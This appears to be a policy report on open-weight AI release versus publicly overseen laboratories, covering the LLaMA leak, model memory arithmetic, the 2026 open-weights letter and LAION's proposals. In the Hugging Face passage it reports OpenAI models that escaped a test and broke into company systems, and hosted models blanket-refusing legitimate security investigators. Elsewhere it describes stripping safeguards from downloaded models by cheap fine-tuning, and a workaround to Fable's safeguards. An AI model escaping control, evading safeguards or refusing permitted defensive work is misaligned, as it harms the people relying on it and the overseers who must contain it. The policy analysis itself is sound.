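# Publicly overseen AI laboratories as an alternative to unrestricted model release

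## The leaked model and the choice it exposed

In debates over AI policy, a public laboratory is a research facility that one or more governments fund and oversee, and that trains or hosts advanced AI models. Private companies now build most such models and offer them in one of two ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it as a file that anyone can download. Publishing the file without checking who downloads it or what they do with it is called unrestricted release.

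In the spring of 2023, the German research group LAION proposed public laboratories as an alternative. It asked governments to build shared supercomputing centres that would develop advanced models under public oversight, publish most of them and hold back only the most dangerous work. Other people want a public laboratory that keeps its models on its own machines. Others would leave development to companies supervised by the state.

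A few weeks before LAION's appeal, someone posted a Meta language model online without the company's permission, and hobbyists were soon running it on laptops. Much of the later disagreement is about what happened in that episode.

### From approved researchers to everyone

Meta announced the model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. LLaMA is a language model, a program that repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and adds it to the end. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. People had to apply for access, which Meta would grant case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. Meta reasoned that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which held back work on bias,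 toxic output and made-up facts.

The smaller versions were surprisingly capable. Meta's accompanying paper, *LLaMA*, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, highlighted the paper's claim that this version would run on a single GPU, the graphics chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI.

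A week later, on a Friday, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly, as the security news site CyberScoop reported, and someone filed a request on Meta's own code repository to add the link there. *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes what followed. Users put the files on GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code and models, and Meta sent takedown requests. One user ran the 65-billion version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Willison ran the 13-billion version on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the same version into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, where people prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

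The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta approved applicants without asking much. That is thin evidence of lax vetting, and stricter vetting would probably have helped less than one might think, because a scheme that sends a copy to every approved person is only as secure as its least careful recipient. Suppose Meta had sent the file to 1,000 people, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on. The probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If each person's chance is one in two hundred, it is over 99 percent. These numbers are invented, since Meta's announcement gives no count of recipients, but the risk rises with each added recipient whatever the true figures are.

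Some researchers did follow the licence. A group at Stanford trained LLaMA further to follow instructions, named the resulting model Alpaca, and withheld its weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* described this as ironic, since people with bad intentions would use the leaked files anyway while conscientious researchers kept to the rules.

### What a copy is, and why nobody can take it back

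The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training. (This report treats weights and parameters as the same thing.) Training starts from more or less random values. A computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across a huge body of text. The program that applies the weights to a new question is short compared with the list of weights and differs little from one model to the next, so anyone with the file of weights can run the model.

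Nearly all the expense goes into producing that file. A common rule of thumb puts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations by this rule. Downloading the finished weights takes an evening, but training the model on a laptop chip doing ten trillion operations a second would take around 1,700 years.

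Recall fails for technical reasons. Every copy is identical to the original. BitTorrent, which carried the LLaMA files, passes pieces of a file directly between the people downloading it, so there is no central machine to switch off. A takedown request can remove a file from GitHub but not from the disks of those who already have it, and the model can run without any contact with its maker. Even a helpful correction depends on the user. Meta has since published a small model called Muse Glimmer, and the instructions with it, in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (August 2026), mention a fault in the earlier files and ask anyone who downloaded them before the fix to download them again, but Meta cannot make anyone do so.

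Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model. CyberScoop pointed out at the time that people with the LLaMA weights could fine-tune the model for whatever purpose they wished, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests also comes from training, so a holder can alter that too. The filters a company runs on a model's inputs and outputs are not included with the weights. Meta strongly recommends that people who deploy Muse Glimmer add such guardrails themselves.

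In 2023, by contrast, people could reach GPT-3 and ChatGPT only through OpenAI's website or its programming interface. The Decoder noted that this let OpenAI set filters against violent or sexual content. This access also lets the company close an account, keep records, or replace a faulty version for every user on the same day. Controlled access extends this arrangement to research. Approved people use or study a model on machines that its holder runs, without receiving the weights.

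Open-weight and open-source models differ in a way that matters for public laboratories, though writers often call any downloadable model "open source". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. An open-source model, in the stricter sense, comes with its weights, code and training data, or enough of them for somebody else to rebuild it. Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model, although Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* uses the other term, in quotation marks. Its permissive Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification, but Meta describes the training data in a single sentence that names public sources, third parties and Meta's own products. Outsiders can therefore run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

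Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the very large Kimi K3, is more careful and consistently writes "open weight" (Willison, 2026). Its licence also requires any business that sells access to models, and whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. This restricts what large hosting firms may lawfully do, but it doesn't control who downloads the file.

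### What fits on a laptop

Whether a person can use a copy depends mostly on memory. Computers store each weight as a number of a certain length in bits, and there are eight bits to a byte, so:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits. At that precision, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA needs 13 × 16 ÷ 8 = 26 GB, too much for most laptops. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values instead of 65,536, but the software scales small groups of weights separately, and the model loses little quality. The same LLaMA then needs 6.5 GB. Willison's 64 GB machine had room for either version, but compression allowed cheaper machines to run the model too. The user with the single A100 must have relied on something similar, since that chip has at most 80 GB of memory and the 65-billion-parameter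 version takes 130 GB at 16 bits.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA, largest | 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| Muse Glimmer, text part | 27.8 billion | 55.6 GB | 13.9 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Muse Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters, of which about 1.8 billion belong to an image-reading component that comes as a separate file. For the remaining text model, the formula predicts 13.9 GB, but Meta's smaller build takes 16.8 GB, or 4.8 bits per weight. The build is larger because the scaling factors take up space and this kind of compression leaves some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. Willison's posts tagged "local-llms" (2026) list Qwen3.6-27B,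 from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 55.6 GB in full and 16.8 GB compressed, where the formula predicts 54 and 13.5.

Muse Glimmer is a fair example of what a good laptop can run in late 2026. The text model needs about 17 GB of memory, including room for the conversation, or about 20 GB with image reading and an add-on that speeds up its output. Either is too much for a machine with 16 GB. Willison likes models of this size because they leave room for other programs on a computer with 32 GB or more. Meta found that compressing the model lowered its accuracy by 1 percent, averaged over 15 benchmarks.

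On a MacBook with Apple's M4 Max chip, Muse Glimmer produces 23.7 tokens a second, or 37.8 with the add-on. Both speeds are faster than most people read. Memory bandwidth limits the speed because the computer has to read the whole 16.8 GB file for every token. At 23.7 tokens a second, that means moving about 400 GB a second.

Kimi K3 is much too large. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, confirms 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights, which gives the 1.4 TB in the table, and Willison found that the download is 1.56 TB. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It consists largely of 896 separate blocks, or experts, and uses only 16 of them for any one token. The card therefore also lists 104 billion active parameters, which would take just 52 GB at 4 bits. That smaller figure can mislead, because the choice of experts changes from token to token, so all of them have to be within quick reach.

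A laptop could fetch the experts from its disk as needed, but a fast drive reads perhaps 7 GB a second, so each token would take roughly seven seconds. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked a newer Alibaba model for one drawing at its highest effort setting, and it generated about 22,000 tokens of reasoning first. At seven seconds per token, that reasoning would take nearly two days.

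In practice, Kimi K3 needs a server. The maintainers of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, report in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that the model barely fits on one Nvidia DGX B300, a machine with eight of the company's largest chips, and would need at least sixteen B200 chips instead. Willison puts the price of such data-centre hardware at around half a million dollars.

The larger model is generally more capable, but the gap varies by task. According to their makers' figures, Muse Glimmer completes 65.9 percent of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, while Kimi K3 completes 84.8 percent. On a scientific programming test, Muse Glimmer scores 43.6 and Kimi K3 scores 58.7. The smaller model is ahead on reasoning over long documents, 80.0 to 74.7. Meta also ran both models on three tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, where Muse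 Glimmer trailed by between 7 and 17 points.

The research group Epoch AI has warned that small open models are more likely than large ones to have been tuned to particular benchmarks, so the gap in everyday work may be larger than benchmark scores suggest. An independent index is consistent with this. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives that laptop-sized model 20 points, well above the median of 11 for comparable models, while its *Kimi* gives 46 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3.

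Still, 20 points is enough for a good deal of work. Willison's copy of Qwen 3.8 27B, working offline, built him a small web tool from a single request, and the same model on a desktop machine navigated a large code base. His main complaint was speed, since the drawing took 21 minutes. He thinks the model would have been competitive with the best proprietary ones a year earlier.

Kimi K3's memory requirements limit who can run it at home, but the model is still available to any organisation with a moderate budget, so the laptop limit is not a safety limit. On the day Moonshot published the model, seven hosting companies were already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Those hosts can set filters or turn customers away. If a group rents sixteen suitable chips and loads the file itself, nobody oversees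 its use except perhaps the owner of the chips.

### Who builds, who uses, who holds a copy

People who argue about "open" and "closed" AI tend to conflate three questions: who builds a model, who may use or study it, and who gets a copy of the weights. Under Meta's plan for LLaMA, a company built the model, approved researchers were to study it, and each of them received a copy of the weights. Within a week the weights had leaked, and people without approval could use the model too. OpenAI, also a company, let far more people use GPT-3 but kept the weights to itself. A developer can therefore give many people use of a model without giving them the weights, and limiting access to a few approved users offers little protection if each of them receives a copy.

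The four positions in the debate answer the questions like this:

| Position | Who builds the model | Who may use or study it | Who gets a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | Anyone able to, in practice mostly companies | Everyone | Everyone |
| Public laboratory that publishes | A laboratory that governments fund and oversee | Everyone, except for the most dangerous work | Everyone, except for the most dangerous work |
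| Public laboratory that restricts access | A laboratory that governments fund and oversee | Approved people, on the laboratory's machines | Nobody outside the laboratory |
| Companies under state supervision | Companies | Customers and inspectors, on terms that the company and the state set | The company, unless the rules let it publish |

Many arguments that seem to support one row support two. If releasing weights is dangerous, that is a reason to favour both restricted public laboratories and supervised companies. The view that a handful of firms should not decide alone which models exist supports a public laboratory, whether or not it publishes its weights. The two kinds of public laboratory would need much the same computers, staff and money, but only one would give out copies of its models. It is possible to favour one and think the other worse than having no public laboratory at all.

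The column on copies also differs from the other two because one of its answers, publishing the weights, cannot be reversed. A government can change the list of approved users next year or move the work to another builder, and a laboratory that has kept its weights can still publish them later. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, but its strength depends on what waiting achieves. Researchers and businesses lose the use of the model in the meantime. If someone else is about to publish an equally capable model, holding back the weights preserves the choice for only a few months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

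## The case for unrestricted release

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, published an open letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model (frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given date). Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists about 270, including Amazon, SpaceX, the French developer Mistral, the Linux Foundation and several venture capital firms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign.

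Commercial interests partly explain which companies take which side. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips, while Anthropic makes money by selling access to models that only it holds. But writers outside the industry make many of the same arguments, and few supporters of open release want developers to publish everything regardless of danger. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Some supporters want independent evaluators to test each model first. Anyone could then download a model that passed and use it as they liked, so the release itself would still be unrestricted.

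### A copy that nobody can switch off

People who rent access to a model can use it only while the company that provides it and that company's government allow it. A downloaded copy of the weights keeps working whatever either of them decides, so anyone whose work depends on a model has a reason to want the weights.

The best example so far is the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone, and did so the same evening. Its older models kept running, and Fable was back in service by July, but customers temporarily lost a product because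 of a dispute they had no part in. Officials could not have cut off people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

The main objection to unrestricted release is that a model can't be switched off once people have downloaded it. Officials told Anthropic that they had issued the order after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards, which keep users from reaching the underlying model's powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the technique narrow and the order unjustified, but if the danger had been serious, switching the model off would have been a remedy. The signatories accept that downloaded models lack this remedy, but reply that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

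Having a copy of a model also gives users less independence than the argument implies, because the largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware. Most users rent that hardware, and a government can give orders to its owner. The argument is strongest for models small enough to run on a machine the user owns.

### Keeping data at home

Organisations such as hospitals and banks hold records that they cannot or will not send to an AI company. If a model's weights are published, they can run it themselves and use it on those records. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US commerce department's telecommunications agency, made this point about health care and finance. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that running a model on the device itself avoids the delay of sending data to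 a data centre and back, which matters for a search-and-rescue drone.

Supporters often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into the company's systems. Staff tried to analyse the attack records with hosted frontier models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then analysed the records with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). They ran it on their own machines, so neither the attack data nor the passwords and keys referred to in the data left the company.

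This is good evidence that blanket refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need the weights, since a provider could exempt verified security teams. Even so, Hugging Face would have needed that exemption before the attack, and it would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company.

### Building on other people's models

Few small firms, universities or poorer countries can afford to train a frontier model, but once a model's weights are published, anyone can adapt it cheaply and without asking permission. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that most governments and start-ups will adapt open models to their own languages and laws. Developers have already made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

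Publication also lowers prices. Any company with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer explain in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). Brookings is also concerned about price, and warns that a handful of closed providers could shape regulation to keep newcomers out.

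Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts most of this. In a reply to the letter on 27 July, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access and give customers more control. He also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The main disagreement is about the most capable models. The argument from access is weaker for these, because everyday tasks such as summarising a clinic's records in Swahili do not require a model that can break into a bank. The signatories themselves advise organisations to keep frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems" and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else.

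However, useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate. A model that is good at finding faults in its owner's code is also good at finding them in other people's. As businesses need more capable models for ordinary software, the argument from access will apply to more of the models that worry Amodei.

### Many eyes

Supporters also borrow an argument from open-source software. Anyone can examine published weights for as long as they like, without the developer's consent. More examiners find more faults, which people can then fix, so published models should become safer over time. Closed models, the signatories argue, can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

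NTIA credited open weights with helping academics and non-profits to study how models work internally and where they are vulnerable, though how much of that work needs a copy of the weights is a separate question. But faults in a model are harder to fix than faults in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually change the line that causes the problem. A model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers, so repair usually means more training, and the old copies stay in circulation. NTIA also noted that experiments on open weights can reveal new methods of attack, some of which work on closed models too.

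Amodei disputes the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. Computer security looks more favourable to defenders, because once someone fixes a flaw in a widely used program, every user can install the fix. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. The many-eyes argument therefore deserves more weight for hacking than for biology, and even for hacking it depends on defenders installing fixes before attackers find the flaws.

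### If American and European developers stopped

The argument with the most pull in Washington is about China:

1. Many businesses, universities and governments want models they can download, because such models are cheap and adaptable.
2. Chinese developers will go on publishing them.
3. If American and European developers stop, most of these users will adopt Chinese models and will not go back to renting closed ones.
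4. Widespread dependence on Chinese models is worse for the United States and its allies than dependence on their own.

Therefore American and European developers should keep publishing.

Much of the evidence comes from a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November with the House select committee on China. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models. They found that the models are inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

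Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details from the House report. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day. The models run on a US provider's machines, so the data goes to that provider rather than to Alibaba. Anysphere built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, a fact that became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

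The committees describe these three companies as illustrative, but broader figures support the same conclusion. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, found that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. The demand is clearly real, although downloads are a loose measure of it because one engineer can download a model many times and never use it.

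The evidence also complicates the argument, because the freedom to publish has not made American open-weight models competitive. American developers were free to publish throughout this period, and American companies turned to Chinese models anyway. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A ban would presumably make American models even less competitive.

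The argument depends on China continuing to publish its models, which is not certain. The chairmen write that Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing restricts access, people who already have copies will keep them, but those copies will fall steadily behind newer models.

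The extent of the harm from relying on Chinese models is also disputed. The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it. The chairmen also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics. Brookings had written in August that calls for restrictions usually cite "little to no supporting evidence" of a threat to national security. It opposes a ban on Chinese models because it expects that shielding American competitors would weaken them. The House report provides some of the missing evidence, though part of it is in a classified annex.

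Garbarino and Moolenaar, two of the sharpest critics of Chinese open-weight models in Congress, want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But they favour more American open-weight models, and want Washington to give the developers access to federal computers and buy their products.

### Safeguards and marginal risk

None of this answers the objection that a user can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, testers used an estimated $4,400 in computing to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. People without the skill or money to do this can look for a version that somebody else has altered. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed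 the safeguards.

Supporters reply that people get around the safeguards of closed models too, as they did with Fable. That is true, but a company that discovers such a trick can still block it. A better reply uses the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

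Suppose that criminals using existing tools would break into 20 hospitals next year, and that publishing a new model would raise the number to 23. The marginal risk is 3 break-ins. If an equally capable model is already available to download, it is close to zero. (The numbers are invented.)

NTIA built its 2024 report around the idea of marginal risk. It counted a risk as marginal only if that risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. The purpose was to avoid regulating open models more strictly than equally dangerous alternatives.

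President Biden had commissioned the report in an executive order of October 2023, and NTIA received 332 public comments. NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. The added risk from hacking was unclear, and NTIA thought that hackers might not bother to change methods that already worked. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted or ever would be. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and restrict access if the risks grew.

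NTIA acknowledged that this plan has a serious weakness, because evidence that a model is dangerous may appear only after its developer has released it, when restriction can no longer work.

A further problem is that small increases in harm add up. If ten successive releases each lead to three more break-ins, the total rises by 30, although no single release looks decisive. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another, but assessing one release at a time will tend to encourage that.

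Model capabilities have changed a great deal since 2024. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an American model that its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. The chairmen cite press reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks that autumn with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins alone do not establish marginal risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with other tools, but they do make NTIA's guess about hackers' habits look dated. Evidence about hacking cannot overturn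 NTIA's finding on biological and chemical weapons, though.

US policy has changed too. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a move from an "innovation first" approach to requiring advance notice of new models. Yet MacCarthy (2026) writes that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the review skips the models that, unlike closed ones, can't be withdrawn after release. NIST's tests of published models can warn defenders, but they come too late to stop a release. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

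The arguments about marginal risk and China are compatible, but they support less than many supporters want. If a Chinese model of equal ability is already public, publishing an American one adds little danger and may win back users. Neither argument helps much when the American model would be the first of its kind, because users have no Chinese equivalent to turn to and the release adds whatever harm the new ability makes possible. On this reasoning, American developers could safely match what is already public but would need some other justification for going beyond it. The best open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, trailing by four to seven months in cyber ability according to a British government estimate from July.

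### Proposals to make open release safer

The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law. It would protect them from penalties when they cooperate against security threats such as distillation, the training of a rival model on their models' outputs. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that, in return, a laboratory would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. They think American open releases lose out partly because the releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers cannot plan around them.

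The bargain could work well for older models, which the leading laboratories currently keep closed and which add little risk once comparable models are public. Its weakness is that a model scheduled for release may fail its evaluation. Then either the release is delayed and developers can't rely on the schedule, or the evaluators come under pressure to pass the model. The offer also binds only laboratories that want the antitrust protection enough to accept the terms.

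Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US government should help fund American open-weight models. He accepts that users can often remove safeguards and that no developer can recall a downloaded model, but he thinks a ban would leave the world with Chinese models and no American influence over their safety. He proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government would publish performance and safety criteria, promise a fixed sum to any American developer whose open-weight model met them, and pay only on delivery, without taking shares in the company. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants federal agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models where they suit the work, building on an existing energy department initiative, and urges closed laboratories to sell American developers the right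 to distil their models.

The argument for such a payment starts from the low prices that supporters praise. A closed laboratory recovers the cost of training by charging for access, but one that publishes its weights has to compete with every host that downloads them. When the price falls to the cost of computing, little remains to pay for training. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers report difficulty raising capital for this reason. Under his scheme, the public would pay for training and users would pay only for computing.

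The plan then depends on its safety criteria. Hedlin believes American researchers can develop better ways to remove dangerous abilities from a model before release and to build in safeguards that users cannot easily strip out. Amodei also sees promise in this, citing work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules. A government that tested models only as their makers shipped them could easily pay for an unsafe one, since Zhipu's model refused about 95 percent of requests until somebody spent $4,400 overcoming its refusals. Testers would need to attack each model with at least as much money and skill as a serious criminal could. If no developer could pass, the government would owe nothing.

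Even if a model passed, the dangerous ones would remain in circulation, and a hacker could choose whichever had the weakest safeguards. Safer American models therefore reduce misuse mainly if Chinese developers adopt the same methods or accept the same limits. Hedlin would share the methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He expects the two countries to agree on matching rules more easily when both publish frontier models. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global to work. He thinks limited cooperation with Beijing on preventing biological weapons is possible because China has its own interest in preventing them.

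## The case for a public laboratory that publishes its models

Hedlin would have governments pay private developers to publish their models, whereas LAION wanted governments to build the models themselves. The group, a registered non-profit, is best known for a collection of captioned images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It had no supercomputer of its own. Hahn reported in *Open-source AI* in April 2023 that its researchers applied for time on government-funded machines such as JUWELS in Jülich, where LAION's scientific director, Jenia Jitsev, led a research group. In Jülich they had trained openCLIP, an open counterpart to an OpenAI model that matches images with text. The public laboratory LAION called for would be a much larger version of this arrangement, which had already worked for the group.

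### A laboratory instead of a pause

The immediate prompt for proposing a public laboratory was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI laboratory to begin a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

LAION replied on 29 March with a petition to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) called the pause "understandable but untenable". They argued that companies and states would continue their work in secret, while public researchers would lose the ability to examine advanced systems. The version that people signed, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), more bluntly called the pause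 "misguided".

Instead of a pause, LAION asked for an international facility modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. It would have at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models, while JUWELS had about 4,000. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run the facility, and democratically elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.

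The facility would train models of GPT-4's class and make them open source in the strict sense, releasing the training data as well as the weights. LAION thought researchers needed the data to understand what a model had learned. Small companies and public bodies could adapt the models while keeping control of their own data. Christoph Schuhmann, a Hamburg computer science teacher and one of LAION's founders, told Hahn that the world would be taking a risk by depending on a few firms' opaque products, which the firms can change without telling anyone.

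LAION also asked for safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology. Leading experts would do high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions. They would study developments that, "according to broad scientific consensus", would predictably do serious harm, and design countermeasures in time. Other researchers and the public would have access to the results.

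LAION's objection to the pause is strong if only conscientious laboratories would observe it. But the institute had asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and LAION did not explain why verification would fail. Nor could the laboratory have replaced the pause in the short run, since governments would have needed years to build it and the pause was meant to start at once. The two groups also disagreed about what makes AI safer. The institute wanted developers to justify their confidence before they trained stronger systems, whereas LAION thought researchers learn about the risks by studying strong systems, and that too few researchers could study them.

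The petition drew 3,627 signatures. Some visitors to openPetition objected that making AI more capable was itself the danger. Another visitor agreed that the world needed such a facility but thought LAION was overselling large language models at the expense of other approaches. The site's progress bar shows a submission date of 1 June 2023, four weeks before the collection was due to close, but a notice to readers on the site says the petitioner never submitted it.

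### A laboratory instead of heavy rules

A month later, while the European Parliament was amending the draft AI Act, LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* warned that new rules for foundation models could make open-source research difficult or impossible in Europe. (A foundation model is a large, general model that others adapt to particular uses.) LAION pointed out that once a group publishes a model, people with no formal relationship to the group can inspect and modify it. Rules written for a company that runs a model as a service fit such a group badly, because the group does not control what others do with its work.

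The supporters included ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies. They asked Parliament to do three things:

- Make it reasonably possible for open-source developers to comply, and where appropriate exempt their models from rules meant for closed services.
- Match the requirements to the actual risk, instead of treating every foundation model as high-risk.
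- Establish large public supercomputing facilities, where researchers could study open-source models at scale and develop new ones "under controlled conditions with public oversight". The highest-risk systems would undergo tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with "robust security controls".

Parliament's text partly confirmed the fear. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* quotes an article of the text that applied the duties to foundation models even when developers provided them under free and open-source licences, though a recital, which explains the law's intent, suggested otherwise. The duties were considerable. The lawyers' network GALA lists risk assessment and mitigation, requirements on design, information and environmental impact, and registration in an EU database, although research and open-source components were largely exempt. LAION's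 greatest fear was that foundation models would count as high-risk by default, but Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* explains that they did not.

LAION's letter offered the laboratory as an alternative to a pause and heavy rules, not to publishing models. The phrase "controlled conditions with public oversight" can sound like a plan to stop people downloading models when quoted out of context, but it appears in the letter alongside two requests to make publishing them easier. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) similarly describes the petition as an attempt to democratise AI both through elected oversight and by making the technology open source.

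LAION's later lobbying supports this reading, because LAION evidently could make its case for open release without the laboratory. In September 2023 it sent Parliament another letter. LAION's summary of that letter, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), mentions neither a public laboratory nor a sandbox. In it, LAION asks lawmakers to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying technology, and to reward organisations that publish their models.

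### Who decides what is too dangerous

LAION's laboratory would publish its models and keep the highest-risk systems in a secured sandbox, two jobs that can conflict. LAION never explicitly wrote that the laboratory would withhold weights, but the sandbox implies it, since security controls around a model achieve little if anyone can download a copy.

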